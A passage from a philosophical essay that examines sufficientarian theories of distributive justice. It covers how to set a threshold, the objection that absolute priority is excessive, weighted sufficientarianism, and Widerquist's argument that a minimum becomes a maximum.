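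Nussbaum's list also has ten thresholds and no rule for choosing between them. Timmer describes two people, Poor and Superpoor, who each fall short in a different capability. Both have priority over someone who has enough of everything. But if the capabilities are incommensurable, as Nussbaum believes, her theory does not determine which person to help when we can help only one. Nussbaum suggests that a cost-benefit analysis may be necessary in such conflicts, though it would not capture everything at stake.

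Axelsen and Nielsen's standard, freedom from duress, is attractive because people can meet it completely. Timmer illustrates the general point with freedom from deprivation. Once someone is free from deprivation, calling her "extremely free" from it adds nothing relevant. If what matters has a maximum, the threshold is that maximum, so nobody has to invent one.

Yet we can know that a requirement has a maximum without knowing where it is. Axelsen and Nielsen use "duress" to mean significant pressure, and pressure comes in degrees. A tenant who spends a third of her income on rent is under some pressure, and one who spends two thirds is under more. Someone has to decide when the pressure becomes significant, and that decision will determine which tenants have enough. We could avoid the decision by requiring freedom from all pressure, but then hardly anyone would ever have enough.

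Huseby gives a different answer in work from 2010 and 2020, using more than one threshold. Timmer reports that Huseby counts absolute priority as an attraction of the view because it prevents gains at the top from outweighing gains for the least well-off. A famous case of Thomas Scanlon's, which Segall mentions, shows why someone might want this. A man is suffering painful electric shocks in a television transmitter room, and rescuing him would interrupt a match that millions of people are enjoying. If we add up everyone's welfare, enough viewers will outweigh him, but absolute priority prevents this if he is below a threshold and they are above it.

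This explains what a threshold could be for, but not where to put one. Any line with the man in agony below it and the people watching football above it would give the right verdict, which leaves a wide range. Other cases would narrow the range only if we already knew whose gains should be able to outweigh whose.

### Too low or too high

Casal and other critics argue that no threshold is acceptable, even if we stop looking for a natural one and just choose the most plausible level. If the threshold is low, it is hard to believe that inequalities above it do not matter, and if it is high, it is hard to believe that everyone below it has the same kind of claim.

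The poverty lines are a rough illustration, since they use money to represent whatever a theorist thinks people should have enough of. If the threshold is the World Bank's line of $3.00 a day, a person living on $3.10 has enough. If nothing matters above the threshold, neither equality nor priority gives us any reason to help her instead of a billionaire. Yet Our World in Data points out that many people above this line have no clean water near their homes and cannot afford a nutritious diet. The line helps direct attention to the poorest people, but no sufficientarian could accept it as the point where distributive justice ends.

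Raising the threshold to cover food, health and comfort helps, though perhaps not enough. Casal imagines a hospital where every patient has enough medicine, food and comfort. The hospital receives a huge donation that includes rooms for visitors, delicious meals and the best films, and the administrators arbitrarily give all these luxuries to a few patients. Casal thinks this would be unfair, and most of the other patients would surely agree. A sufficientarian could say that patients without the luxuries do not have enough, but that would raise the threshold to a very comfortable level.

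Some economists want a much higher line. An article on GlobalDev proposes an upper poverty line of at least $21.50 a day in 2017 prices, because extra consumption begins to matter much less to people's well-being around that level. Britain's national line is higher, at roughly $30 a day. Indifference to inequality is more plausible above such a line, but about 80% of the world's population lives below it.

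Now suppose the threshold is $30 a day, and we can give one extra dollar a day either to Mina, who lives on $2, or to Tom, who lives on $29. Under the headcount rule, we should help Tom, since the dollar would give him enough. If we add up shortfalls, it makes no difference whom we help, because the total falls from $29 to $28 either way. Both answers are absurd, because "not enough" now describes both people who cannot afford food and people who cannot quite afford the life of a modest British household.

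Crisp and Huseby have a good reply, because their views are prioritarian below the threshold. If we minimize squared shortfalls, for instance, helping Mina leaves a score of 730 and helping Tom leaves 784, so we should help Mina. But this rule is prioritarian for four fifths of humanity, and it differs from ordinary prioritarianism only in how it treats the rest. The more reasonable the high threshold becomes, the less it affects what the rule recommends. Absolute priority also looks worse as the threshold rises, because a $30 threshold gives people at $29 precedence over everyone at $31, even though they are only slightly worse off.

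### Drawing more than one line

Several thresholds might avoid both problems. With one line at $3 and another at $30, Mina falls below both and Tom only below the higher one, so Mina comes first. A person who reaches $3.10 no longer goes from absolute priority to none, because she is still below the higher line. The World Bank also uses several lines in its statistics, with higher ones of $4.20 and $8.30 for middle-income countries, where extreme poverty is less common.

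The original problem returns inside the middle band, though. The theory treats a person on $4 and a person on $29 alike unless it also gives priority within bands. Adding the Bank's two higher lines would separate people on $4 from people on $8, but it would leave everyone between $8.30 and $30 together. As with Benbaji's several thresholds, each new line makes the view harder to distinguish from prioritarianism. Each line's position also needs a justification, so a theorist who could not explain why the threshold was $3 rather than $3.10 would now have to justify four numbers.

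Extra thresholds are more convincing if each has its own rationale. Huseby's do, since people need one amount to subsist and another to be content. It makes sense to address a threat to someone's life before her discontent, and nobody could accuse Huseby of adding the lower threshold merely to deal with a counterexample. His lower threshold is also the most defensible that philosophers have proposed, because people die below it. But the higher threshold determines where distributive justice stops, and it faces the difficulties of using contentment as a standard.

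### Conventions and birthdays

Sufficientarians can also deny that they need a precise threshold. Timmer says that the lack of an exact point between having and lacking enough does not mean there is no difference between them. Day and night also differ, although there is no exact moment when one becomes the other.

This is a good answer to the claim that vagueness makes the distinction meaningless, but it is less useful for deciding what to do. Suppose everyone agrees that people below $20 lack enough and people above $30 have it, but disagrees about those in between. Timmer suggests that in unclear cases we could act as if the person does not have enough, or put the burden of proof on those who say that she does. Both rules are humane, but treating every doubtful case as a shortfall raises the working threshold to $30, where the problems of a high line begin. Timmer accepts that critics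 can then ask exactly where the grey area ends, and thinks that public policy has to tolerate a limited amount of arbitrariness.

A sufficientarian could defend a precise poverty line in the same way that we defend a legal voting age. Many countries let people vote at 18, though nobody believes that people suddenly gain political judgment on that birthday. We accept the age limit because testing everyone's judgment would be expensive and open to abuse, and because any age within a few years of 18 would work about as well.

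The comparison supports thresholds in policy more than in moral theory. The age of 18 matters only as a convenient substitute for maturity, and we might drop it if we could measure maturity easily and fairly. The thresholds that Crisp, Huseby and Nussbaum defend are not meant to be substitutes for anything. Age and income limits also differ in practice, because someone aged 17 only has to wait, while someone just above an income limit may go without help for the rest of her life.

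A better reply is that prioritarians also have to make arbitrary choices. They must decide how much more a benefit matters when its recipient is worse off. Suppose we can raise Ada's welfare from 25 to 36 or Ben's from 100 to 144. Whom we should help depends on the formula we use to turn welfare into moral value.

| Value of a person at level x | Gain from helping Ada | Gain from helping Ben | Better choice |
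|---|---|---|---|
| √x | 1 | 2 | Ben |
| log x (natural) | 0.36 | 0.36 | Tie |
| −1/x | 0.012 | 0.003 | Ada |

All three formulas give priority to the worse off, and nothing in nature determines which to use. If we can fairly ask sufficientarians why the threshold is 100 and not 101, we can also ask prioritarians why they prefer the square root to the logarithm.

But some mistakes are more serious than others. A slight error in a prioritarian's formula makes everyone's claims slightly too strong or too weak, while a slight error in a threshold with absolute priority makes a few people's claims completely wrong, because they take precedence over everyone above the line when they shouldn't, or the reverse. Arneson's principle is that small changes in the facts should not produce large changes in what we ought to do. Shields's bent curve satisfies this principle, so the comparison with prioritarian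 weights is a good defense of his view but a poor defense of Crisp's.

### Timmer's political thresholds

Timmer goes further and argues that a threshold can matter to justice even if it has no basis in nature. He finds two ideas in Frankfurt's definition of having enough. On the first, a person has enough when she is actually content, so the threshold is a fact about her that we can try to discover. Timmer calls this natural sufficientarianism, and he admits that such thresholds may not exist or may not matter. On the second, which he calls political sufficientarianism, she has enough when it is reasonable for her to be content, so the threshold depends on what people owe one another. Defenders of the political version claim only that the most plausible account of justice has to use a threshold, not that thresholds are like the constants in physics.

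A fair democratic procedure can then set the exact level. If someone asks why it is $30 and not $29, it may be enough to say that citizens chose $30 after a fair debate and can challenge the decision. This answer would satisfy no one if a rich country voted for $3, but Timmer can say that there are reasons to reject levels that are plainly too low or too high, and that the vote chooses among the rest. Legislatures set the voting age this way, and the approach deals well with the complaint that we cannot find the threshold.

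Timmer answers the charge of fetishism by pointing to Rawls's priority for basic liberties over equal opportunity. Once a person's liberties are secure, her claims fall from the highest priority to a lower one, and the state may even reduce her opportunities in order to protect someone else's liberties. Timmer says that if letting a claim drop like this is fetishism, "priority fetishism" would be a better name for it, and the charge applies to Rawls too. Timmer thinks the only theories that avoid the charge are those based on one simple good or on several goods that we cannot compare.

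This shows that the complaint also applies to other theories, but not that it is mistaken. H. L. A. Hart and others, for example, criticized Rawls for his absolute priorities. It is also unclear whether so few theories escape the complaint. Someone who cares about both health and income could trade them off at a gradually changing rate, without giving priority to any range of either. And Timmer accepts that prioritarianism, the view most critics of thresholds would put in their place, escapes it.

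### What value does a threshold serve?

Even if we could agree on a level, Segall would ask why an outcome is better when people reach it. He considers the claim that lifting people over a threshold matters more than equally large benefits that lift no one over it, and the claim that any benefit below the threshold outweighs every benefit above it. In both cases, he asks for whom this special importance is good.

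In an example Segall borrows from Paul Weirich, a spoonful of caviar would increase welfare equally for Jones, who is homeless and hungry, and Smith, who is wealthy and loves caviar. Jones is just below the threshold and Smith just above it. Sufficientarians would all give the caviar to Jones, but they cannot justify this by saying that he would gain more from it.

Perhaps it is good for other people. Smith may sleep better if his neighbors are not desperate, and a society may work better if all of its members can take part in it. Segall tests these suggestions with a threshold of 20 and two people, whose levels could be:

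- 19 and 25
- 21 and 22

Sufficientarians prefer the second outcome because both people have enough in it. But it is not better for the better-off person, who loses 3 units, or for the two people taken together, whose total welfare falls from 44 to 43.

Segall concludes that the value of sufficiency must be impersonal, meaning that it does not depend on anything being good for anyone. Equality and desert are values of this kind. He argues that no such value fits a threshold. Ending poverty, preventing exploitation and strengthening democracy are all good, but he thinks this is because of something more basic, such as welfare, equality or desert, and 20 is not a special level for any of these.

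A sufficientarian could insist that freedom from deprivation is basic too. Segall would ask what is bad about deprivation other than how little welfare deprived people have. But prioritarians are not much better placed. Segall agrees that they would also give the caviar to Jones, and that they could not justify this by how much he gains either. If they say that benefits matter more to justice when they go to worse-off people, they have only restated their view. Still, they have the advantage of needing to explain only why being worse off strengthens a claim, while a sufficientarian must also explain why it stops doing so above a certain level.

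Segall limits his argument to claims about which outcomes are better, so it does not apply directly to Timmer's political sufficientarianism, which is a view about what people owe one another. Timmer still has to say why reasonable people would agree to a threshold instead of a sliding scale on which claims weaken as people become better off. One reason is that with a threshold, citizens know what they can demand and courts can check whether they have received it. A sliding scale would be much harder to enforce. These are strong reasons for a government to guarantee a minimum, but they support using a threshold as a tool, and a prioritarian could accept all of them.

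## Two worlds compared: the price of absolute priority

Even if sufficientarians could answer Segall, and everyone agreed on a threshold that mattered in itself, they would still have to say how much a society should give up to bring people up to it. Knight quotes Crisp's answer, that "absolute priority is to be given to benefits to those below the threshold", and Huseby's, that people below his highest threshold "should have absolute priority over individuals above" it. If they are right, no loss above the threshold can outweigh a gain below it. Knight's excessiveness objection is that absolute priority sacrifices too much of everything else.

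The objection to absolute priority applies even to versions of sufficientarianism that avoid two better-known objections. A sufficientarian can avoid the inverted priority objection by caring how far below the threshold people are, and the indifference objection by applying equality or priority among people who have enough. But neither change helps when a gain below the threshold conflicts with something valuable above it. Under lexical priority, equality and other values matter only when options are equally good for the people who lack enough, so they will rarely affect the decision.

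### One unit for Ben, a hundred from Ada

Knight's simplest comparison has two people and a threshold of 100 units. In one world, Ada has 200 units and Ben has 99. In the other, each has 100. Crisp and Huseby's principle favors the second world, although Ada has 100 fewer units there and Ben has only 1 more.

The second world is perfectly equal, but defenders of lexical priority cannot count this in its favor, because on their view equality carries no weight while Ben's claim is unmet. Its equality makes the example more damaging to them, because readers who prefer the first world do so even though it is much less equal.

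A defender might say that the numbers are misleading because 99 and 100 look almost the same, while having enough is very different from lacking it. Knight answers that 99 and 100 do differ little in benefit, and that it is sufficientarians who think the moral difference is enormous. He also thinks we could make the same point without units. Suppose a normal life lasts 80 years, and a hospital can extend either one patient's life from 79 years to 80 or another's from 80 to 100. If people below the threshold have absolute priority, the hospital must give the first patient one more year instead of giving the second patient twenty.

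This example uses one of Nussbaum's capabilities. Knight thinks that replacing a single scale with a list of capabilities makes the problem worse, because each capability has its own threshold. Avoiding the smallest shortfall in any one of them would justify denying any gain, however large, to someone who barely has enough of everything. Small shortfalls are possible because, as he points out, all ten of Nussbaum's capabilities come in degrees rather than being something people either have or lack completely.

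He may be reading too much into Nussbaum's theory, though. The passage he quotes says that delivering a basic level of capability is a necessary condition of justice. This implies that the hospital's country is unjust if the first patient dies at 79. It does not settle which of two patients the hospital should treat in a country that will be unjust anyway.

### Crisp's exemption for trivial benefits

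Crisp's more direct reply is that only "nontrivial benefits" have absolute priority. If Ben's one unit is trivial, Crisp can agree that Ada should keep her 200.

Nils Holtug, whom Knight cites, replies that the difference between a trivial benefit and a nontrivial one may be tiny. Suppose the smallest nontrivial benefit is 2 units. Raising Ben from 98.01 to 100 would then have almost no weight, while raising him from 98 to 100 would outweigh any loss to people above the threshold. Exempting trivial benefits therefore only moves the sharp cutoff, because a hundredth of a unit in the size of Ben's benefit now determines whether it gets absolute priority.

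It also creates a problem about benefits to people below the threshold. If a program would give 1.99 units each to a million people who don't have enough, Crisp has to say whether a million trivial benefits add up to something important. If they don't, he will neglect a program that does a great deal of good for the people he most wants to help. If they do, he needs to explain why small benefits add up for them but not for people above the threshold.

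Crisp himself objects to absolute priority in other theories. He argues that always putting the worst off first would let the smallest benefit to the fewest people outweigh any benefit to anyone else, and calls this "almost as absurd as leveling down". His own theory avoids the same objection only through its exemption for trivial benefits.

### Ten people, or ten billion

Knight next compares a world in which ten people have 200 units and one has 99 with a world in which all eleven have 100. Lexical priority again favors the second world, although ten people lose 100 units each so that one can gain 1. It would still favor that outcome if everyone else on Earth started with 200 units and lost half.

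Some philosophers deny that numbers matter in this way. John Taurek argued in 1977 that we have no general duty to save the larger of two groups, and Derek Parfit replied, "Each counts for one. That is why more count for more." Knight connects Parfit's reply to the idea that everyone deserves equal concern and respect. Sufficientarians can say that equal concern means special concern for people who lack enough, but Knight thinks this is too narrow if it allows one person's interest to override everyone else's.

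Yet sufficientarians may see this as an advantage. In *Sufficiency or Priority?*, Benbaji reads Crisp's version as an attempt to limit the moral significance of numbers. Crisp and Huseby both object to letting many people with little at stake outweigh one person who is suffering badly.

Scanlon's transmitter room is a strong example for defenders of absolute priority because hardly anyone would let a man keep suffering electric shocks so that football fans could watch a match, however many fans there were.

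Knight replies that a theory can add up benefits and still make it very hard for minor conveniences to justify severe suffering. One way is to count extra beneficiaries for less the better off they are, a weighting Crisp rejected because of the Beverly Hills case. In a strong version, each extra viewer might count for half as much as the one before, so a billion viewers would together count for less than twice as much as the first. That would protect the man, but the billionth viewer would hardly matter.

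The second reply is that we already accept such trade-offs. Holtug gives the example of building a major bridge, which shortens many people's journeys but predictably kills or seriously injures some workers. If many small benefits could never outweigh a severe harm, most large building projects would seem gravely unjust. But a bridge may also bring some people large benefits, for instance by letting them reach a hospital or a job.

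Knight therefore imagines an airport that can either overhaul its shabbiest terminal or replace it. The overhaul carries no risk of serious injury, while building a new terminal will probably cause a handful. The new terminal would add no flights or jobs, but it would give ten million passengers a year shorter queues and more pleasant surroundings. He thinks it is morally permissible for the airport to build it.

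Many people would agree, perhaps because the workers chose a risky job and were paid for it. Knight says sufficientarians cannot give this explanation, since they want to prevent people from falling below the threshold even through their own choices. This is a fair answer to Crisp and Huseby, but it does not show that the passengers' convenience justifies the injuries. If the people at risk were local residents who had never agreed to the risk, the case for the new terminal would look much weaker.

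To explain why the airport and the transmitter room seem so different, Knight follows the philosopher Iwao Hirose, who suspects that our reaction to the transmitter room is biased because we can picture the victim, while the viewers are anonymous. Knight adds that intuitions about very large numbers are unreliable. Both points are reasonable, but the man in the transmitter room is certain to suffer, while each worker at the airport faces only a small risk. Someone could think this difference matters without having that bias. The airport example shows that we accept some risk of severe harm for convenience, but it doesn't show that enough football fans could justify leaving the man where he is.

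### Saints and sinners

Knight's third comparison is about what people deserve. Half the population are "saints", who work tirelessly in rewarding jobs that benefit others. The other half are "sinners", who are just as talented but lounge around, or even burn down their own houses. The saints deserve 200 units each and the sinners 90. In one world, the saints have 200 and the sinners 99. In the other, the saints have 100 and the sinners 200. Lexical priority favors the second world because everyone there has enough, although the saints get half of what they deserve and the sinners get more than double.

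Most other theories of distribution would also rank the second world higher if desert were left out, because its total is slightly larger, its gap is slightly smaller, and its worst-off group is better off. The case will therefore not persuade readers who doubt that anyone deserves more than anyone else. But if desert does matter, a utilitarian or a prioritarian can add it to their theory and give it as much weight as they like, while a defender of lexical priority can use it only to break ties.

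Huseby accepts this, and says responsibility matters only between people who are equally badly off. He imagines one person who is badly off through bad luck and another who is even worse off, but responsible only for the difference between them. He would give a unit to the second person. Knight may well agree if their levels are 20 and 21, because giving the unit to either would be reasonable. He objects to cases where a tiny gain below the threshold brings a huge loss in terms of desert.

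Paula Casal has suggested a compromise with luck egalitarianism, the view that inequalities are unjust unless they result from people's own choices. In her version, people's choices can justify some inequalities but never leaving anyone without enough. Knight points out that this compromise still favors the world in which the sinners have twice as much as the saints.

People make bad choices despite strong incentives not to, so a defender cannot rely on society to discourage them. The state could often prevent these choices only by restricting people's freedom or threatening to cut off their support, and sufficientarians would particularly dislike such threats.

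A reviewer of Knight's article suggested, as a political defense, that governments already neglect poor people for fear of helping the undeserving, so perhaps philosophers should say as little as possible about desert. Knight answers that we should choose a theory of justice because the reasons support it, not because it helps a political cause. He also doubts that such an extreme position would help the cause.

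Putting responsibility first would be no better. If people had a claim to enough only when they were not to blame for lacking it, we might have to leave the reckless driver at the side of the road. Knight concludes that we have to weigh sufficiency and responsibility against each other.

### Unfairness among people who have enough

Knight thinks nobody had made his fourth objection before. It uses three people, who can have:

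- 200, 200 and 99
- 300, 100 and 100

Under lexical priority, the second option is better because the third person gains the unit she needs to have enough. But the second person loses 100 units, and the first person, who was already at least as well off as everyone else, gains 100. The Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0 (perfect equality) to 1 (maximum inequality), is about 0.13 for the first option and 0.27 for the second.

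Applying equality or priority once everyone has enough does not help here. Under lexical priority, we must choose the second option before considering either value, and that choice takes away half of what the second person had.

This case seems to conflict with the comparison between Ada and Ben. Knight wants us to prefer the less equal world there, but the more equal one here. He acknowledges that Nielsen noticed this tension in an earlier version of his argument, and he responds by relying on priority for the worse off instead of equality. A prioritarian can agree with him about both cases. For example, if we add up the square roots of people's levels, Ada and Ben's unequal world scores 24.09 and the equal one 20, while for the three people, the first option scores 38.23 and the second 37.32.

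Crisp could answer that the Beverly Hills case shows priority has no force among people who are well off. Knight replies with a cleaner example, in which the only two people in the world are the best-off people who have ever lived. Advantaged has 999 units and Most Advantaged has 1,000. He thinks we still have slightly more reason to help Advantaged. Intuitions about lives so much better than any we know are hard to trust, so this example is unlikely to persuade anyone who agrees with Crisp.

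His next version is more convincing. Advantaged has one unit less because someone now dead racially discriminated against her in favor of Most Advantaged. Huseby condemns discrimination as disrespectful, but that is not enough to explain why a spare unit should go to Advantaged, because the discriminator is dead and the disrespectful act is over. If we think she should get the unit, our reason has to be that the remaining inequality is unfair.

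### Putting a number on priority

Knight suggests that sufficientarians give up lexical priority and adopt weighted sufficientarianism, which Shields's shift thesis already allows. Knight's preferred version has four goals: bringing people to the threshold or closer to it, increasing the total, helping the worse off, and reflecting what people are responsible for.

Suppose each unit below the threshold of 100 counts k times as much as a unit above it. In the unequal world, Ada has 200 units and Ben has 99, so 199 units are below the threshold and 100 are above it, which makes this world worth 199k + 100. In the equal world, both have 100 units, which makes it worth 200k. The equal world wins only if k is more than 100. Knight uses k = 101 to show that a weighted view can still be excessive. The unequal world then scores 20,199 and the equal world 20,200, so Ada still has to lose 100 units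 for Ben to gain one.

With ten people at 200, the first world is worth 1,099k + 1,000 and the second is worth 1,100k, so the second is worth more only if k is greater than 1,000. With n people at 200, k has to be greater than 100n. Whatever finite weight we choose, gains to enough people above the threshold can outweigh the shortfall of one person below it.

Defenders of absolute priority fear that many small losses above the threshold could outweigh one person's large gain below it. Suppose rescuing the man in the transmitter room would give him 50 units, all below the threshold, while each viewer would lose a hundredth of a unit above it. If k, the weight on units below the threshold, is 1,000, the viewers outweigh him once there are more than five million of them. If k were a million, they would outweigh him only if there were more than five billion, but Ben's one unit would then justify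 taking 100 units from each of 9,999 people. No single value of k gives the answer most people want in both cases.

A weighted view does better if units also count for more the further below the threshold someone is. The man in agony could then have a very strong claim and Ben a fairly weak one. But the man would be protected mostly because he is so badly off, which a prioritarian can also take into account, and the combined claims of a large enough audience could still outweigh his.

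In the other two comparisons, the second world ranks higher at any positive k, because it has one more unit below the threshold and the same number above it. A weighted view needs a separate principle of desert to favor the saints, and a principle of equality or priority above the threshold to favor the fairer distribution among the three people.

Knight expects weighted sufficientarians to combine the threshold with a prioritarian formula. A simple version adds up the square roots of people's levels, plus a bonus of b for each person who has enough. The table compares this with the first method.

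| First world | Second world | Second wins if k is | Second wins if b is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200, 99 | 100, 100 | over 100 | over 4.09 |
| Ten at 200, one at 99 | Eleven at 100 | over 1,000 | over 41.37 |
| Saints 200, sinners 99 | Saints 100, sinners 200 | any positive number | any positive number |
| 200, 200, 99 | 300, 100, 100 | any positive number | over 0.91 |

A bonus of 2 would let Ada keep her 200 units but would still favor the less fair distribution among the three people. To agree with Knight about both cases, a sufficientarian would have to keep the bonus below 0.91 and explain why it should be that small but not zero.

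Knight concedes that this is a burden. A weighted sufficientarian has to defend a prioritarian formula and a threshold, and say how much reaching the threshold matters compared with everything else. Lexical priority needs no such weight, which he admits is an attraction. He does not think the extra complexity is a decisive objection, but he assumes that the threshold matters instead of arguing for it. If Segall is right that no basic value supports the threshold, the bonus for reaching it should be zero, and the view becomes prioritarianism.

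### Absolute priority over some people only

In *Weighted sufficientarianisms*, Timmer (2022) replies to Knight. He agrees that giving people below the threshold weighted priority over those above it is better than giving them lexical priority, but he thinks Knight overlooks some ways to use weights. He also reads Knight as rejecting weighted sufficientarianism in favor of prioritarianism. This overstates Knight's position, since Knight calls the weighted view promising and says it would make sufficientarian theories much more plausible.

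Timmer would weigh even the two goals he distinguished earlier, lifting people over the threshold and helping those below it, against each other. If lifting people over the threshold always came first, the inverted priority objection would return. If only closeness to the threshold counted whenever some people had to fall short, the fact that someone had enough would have no value of its own.

Timmer's own proposal uses two thresholds that are far apart. The lower one might be the level at which people can meet their basic needs, and the upper one the level at which they have more than enough for a very good life. Gains below the lower threshold have lexical priority over gains above the upper one. All other conflicts are settled by weighing the gains against each other. If the upper threshold is 300, for example, Ada at 200 is in the middle band, so her 100 units can outweigh Ben's one.

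The proposal prevents benefits to the very rich, however many of them there are, from outweighing benefits to the very poor, which ordinary prioritarianism does not. But it still has some of the problems that Knight describes. Timmer accepts that a minor gain for one person below the lower threshold would outweigh an extra year of good life for each of a billion people above the upper one. He replies that such choices rarely arise, and that there may not be a billion people above the upper threshold. He cites an estimate that only about 295,450 people worldwide had more than $30 million in 2020.

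If the upper threshold is that high, though, it does not help the man in the transmitter room. Almost all the football fans would be in the middle band, where enough of them could still outweigh him.

Knight also put a case about responsibility to Timmer. A vindictive person below the lower threshold releases a chemical that takes a year off the life of everyone above the upper one. We can either restore those years or give the vindictive person a brief, pleasant smell. Timmer answers that the smell is a trivial benefit, so the person has no claim of justice to it. But this is Crisp's exemption, and Holtug's reply applies again. Timmer also suggests that the vindictive person may have forfeited any claim to more benefits. This answer is more promising, but it lets responsibility override the claims of someone who lacks enough.

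Timmer's rules can also rank policies in a circle, so that whichever one a government chooses, another is better. Suppose a unit counts for 100 below the lower threshold, 10 between the thresholds and 1 above the upper one. A government can give 1 unit to someone at the bottom, 20 units to people in the middle, or 300 units to people at the top. Helping the middle beats helping the bottom by 200 to 100, and helping the top beats helping the middle by 300 to 200. But helping the bottom beats helping the top, because the bottom has lexical priority over the top.

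Timmer could break the circle by denying that gains at the top can outweigh the 20 units in the middle. But any gain in the middle, however small, outweighs some smaller gain at the bottom, and that smaller gain outweighs any gains at the top. To be consistent, he would have to say that every gain in the middle also outweighs any gains at the top, which is Huseby's absolute priority for everyone below the upper threshold. He could avoid this conclusion by ignoring very small gains at the bottom, but he would then depend even more heavily on the exemption for trivial benefits.

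*Intergenerational Justice and Freedom from Deprivation* (Timmer 2024) applies a similar view to what one generation owes another, giving freedom from deprivation lexical priority in some cases and weighted priority in others. Other sufficientarians still defend absolute priority more broadly. According to its publisher's description, *A New Theory of Sufficientarian Justice* (Nielsen 2026) gives absolute priority to meeting people's basic needs and recognizes eight spheres of capabilities that matter to justice. If people can fall slightly short in any of these spheres, Knight's objection to lists of capabilities applies to Nielsen's list too.

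## Widerquist's speed limit: how a floor absorbs every resource

Absolute priority gets much of its appeal from another of Crisp's examples. Ten people lead terrible lives, at level 1 on his welfare scale, while 15,000 lead excellent ones, at level 98. We can either relieve the pain of the ten, raising each to 51, or give each of the 15,000 a very good chocolate, raising them to 99. On the weights from the Beverly Hills case, the pain relief is worth 3,775 per person, or 37,750 in total, while the chocolates are worth 3 each, or 45,000 in total. A prioritarian who adds up these values must therefore choose the chocolates. Different weights would only change how many chocolates it takes to outweigh the pain relief. Crisp concludes that the pain relief should come first, however many people would enjoy a chocolate.

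Widerquist (2010), in *How the Sufficiency Minimum Becomes a Social Maximum*, argues that if trivial benefits to the well-off can never outweigh serious suffering, a society will have nothing left for goals beyond bringing everyone up to a minimum. The minimum becomes a maximum, because nobody may have more than enough. He argues that defenders of this verdict would not want that consequence. Sufficientarianism seems to ask for something substantial but affordable, which leaves a society free to pursue other goals once everyone has reached the minimum.

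Widerquist calls his target the negative thesis but defines it more broadly than Casal does. His version includes the claim that no number of trivial benefits to well-off people can outweigh a significant benefit to someone badly off, which is a form of absolute priority. Someone who only denies that equality and priority matter above the threshold could still give some weight to benefits above it, and his argument would not apply to her view.

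### One mile per hour at a time

Widerquist separates two reasons why a person may lack enough. She may have too little income, even though she is healthy and safe. Or illness, disability, an accident or a crime may keep her below the threshold, even though her income would be enough for a healthy person. He then makes three factual assumptions:

- A society can give every healthy person enough income.
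- It cannot protect or cure everyone whose health or safety problems leave them without enough, even if it spends all its resources on them.
- Spending more on health and safety will still relieve suffering and bring more people up to the threshold.

Now suppose a government lowers the speed limit by one mile per hour. Well-off drivers lose a little time, but slightly fewer innocent people die or suffer serious injuries. A 35-mile trip, for example, takes 26 seconds longer at 69 miles per hour than at 70. Slower traffic might cost a few people so much income that they no longer have enough, but the government can compensate them with money, which it cannot do for the dead. If no number of small inconveniences can outweigh one serious injury, the government must lower the limit.

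The same reasoning applies at 69, at 68 and so on. Widerquist thinks the cuts could stop if the roads became completely safe, if no cars were left, or if another cut would damage the economy so much that it pushed more people below the threshold than it saved, even after compensation. He thinks we would probably have to give up buses and airplanes too, and that we would have to redesign cities around the safest transport, however slow.

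If society may never choose chocolate over pain relief, it may not produce even the chocolates in Crisp's example. Transporting them and their ingredients will cause some accidents that leave innocent people in serious pain, so society would have to close down the chocolate industry.

The same problem arises in medicine because some people can reach the threshold only at enormous cost. Suppose five people have a rare disease, and a $10 billion treatment would give them enough. If well-off people would otherwise spend the money on restaurants and holidays, absolute priority requires society to pay for the treatment. The next disease might affect two people and cost $20 billion to treat. Widerquist expects such cases to continue until nobody has anything left to consume above the threshold.

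### What a single choice hides

Crisp's example involves one decision, after which the rich still have excellent lives. Suppose instead that they face a similar decision repeatedly, and each rich person gives up one unit every time to help a different ten people. If the threshold is 25, the rich reach it after 73 rounds. By then, 730 people have gained 50 units each. The 15,000 rich people never gave up more than one unit at a time, but each has lost 73 in total, which is more than anyone they helped has gained.

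This is most awkward for a sufficientarian who disregards only trivial losses above the threshold. She might refuse to take 73 units from one person to give 50 to another, but her rule allows her to take them one at a time. She could judge whole policies instead of single steps, but would then have to say which steps belong to the same policy. Crisp's principle avoids this inconsistency because it allows taking all 73 units at once, so the repeated choices only make it clearer how large a loss he already accepts.

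Widerquist also directs the argument at Benbaji, who thinks the size of a benefit matters more than the number of people who receive it. But Widerquist claims too much here, because in *Sufficiency or Priority?* Benbaji rejects Crisp's absolute priority and allows very large numbers of people to outweigh the size of a benefit. His example is free trade, which brings small gains to many consumers and large losses to producers who are put out of work. He thinks large enough numbers can justify it, and notes that we tend to compensate the people it harms. By the same reasoning, the time saved by enough drivers could justify a speed limit of 70, though we cannot compensate people who die.

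Crisp could object, as he did to Temkin, that his examples are meant to isolate the relevant factors, not to describe the real world. This is a good answer to a critic who adds facts to a case to change the verdict. But Widerquist accepts the verdict for the sake of argument and applies it repeatedly, and a principle of distribution has to work for more than one decision.

### Do the assumptions hold?

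Widerquist considers his three assumptions reasonable and uncontroversial, and offers no evidence for them. One is that a society can give every healthy person enough income, which depends on the threshold. A rich country could easily bring everyone up to $3 a day, but the world is very far from bringing everyone up to $30. If this assumption is false, meeting the threshold takes even more resources, because raising incomes could use up the money before any was spent on rare diseases.

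The second assumption is safe for any threshold that requires a reasonably long life or freedom from severe pain, since some conditions will probably always be impossible to relieve. But these cases do not use up resources by themselves. Widerquist agrees that we would have no duty to spend anything on suffering we could do nothing to reduce, so the expensive cases are those in which money does some good.

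His argument therefore depends mostly on the third assumption, and it needs a stronger version than the one he states. More spending must not only help but keep helping until nobody has anything left above the threshold. Suppose a country produces $100 billion of goods a year, needs $60 billion to give everyone an adequate income, and can spend $25 billion on health and safety before further spending achieves nothing. It would have $15 billion left for chocolates and holidays, even though some people still did not have enough.

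A real country probably wouldn't run out of useful things to do so soon. It could always build more crash barriers or pay for more research into rare diseases. But each extra dollar would be less likely to help anyone, so Widerquist's conclusion depends partly on whether even very small chances of helping someone have absolute priority.

The economy sets a more definite limit. Suppose the next cut in the speed limit would save ten people from falling below the threshold but push six others below it through lost production, even after compensation. The government should make that cut. If the following cut would save eight people and push nine below, the government should stop before making it, perhaps at 50 miles per hour. The argument would then not eliminate cars, because production pays for hospitals and trucks bring food.

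Incentives could stop the argument in a similar way. If people could keep nothing above the threshold, many would work less, and there would be less to spend on the sick. Widerquist says sufficientarians would find it harder than Rawlsians to accept well-off people's demands for incentives. But a government that cannot force surgeons to operate has to pay them enough that they keep operating, whether or not it approves of their demands.

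In practice, then, many people would probably keep more than enough, but they could keep their luxuries only if taking them away would do more harm than good to people below the threshold. They would therefore not be free to enjoy whatever is left once the minimum is in place. The government would still have to ban a Sunday drive that added nothing to production, unless people would work less without it.

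### Counting only low income, or adding a higher threshold

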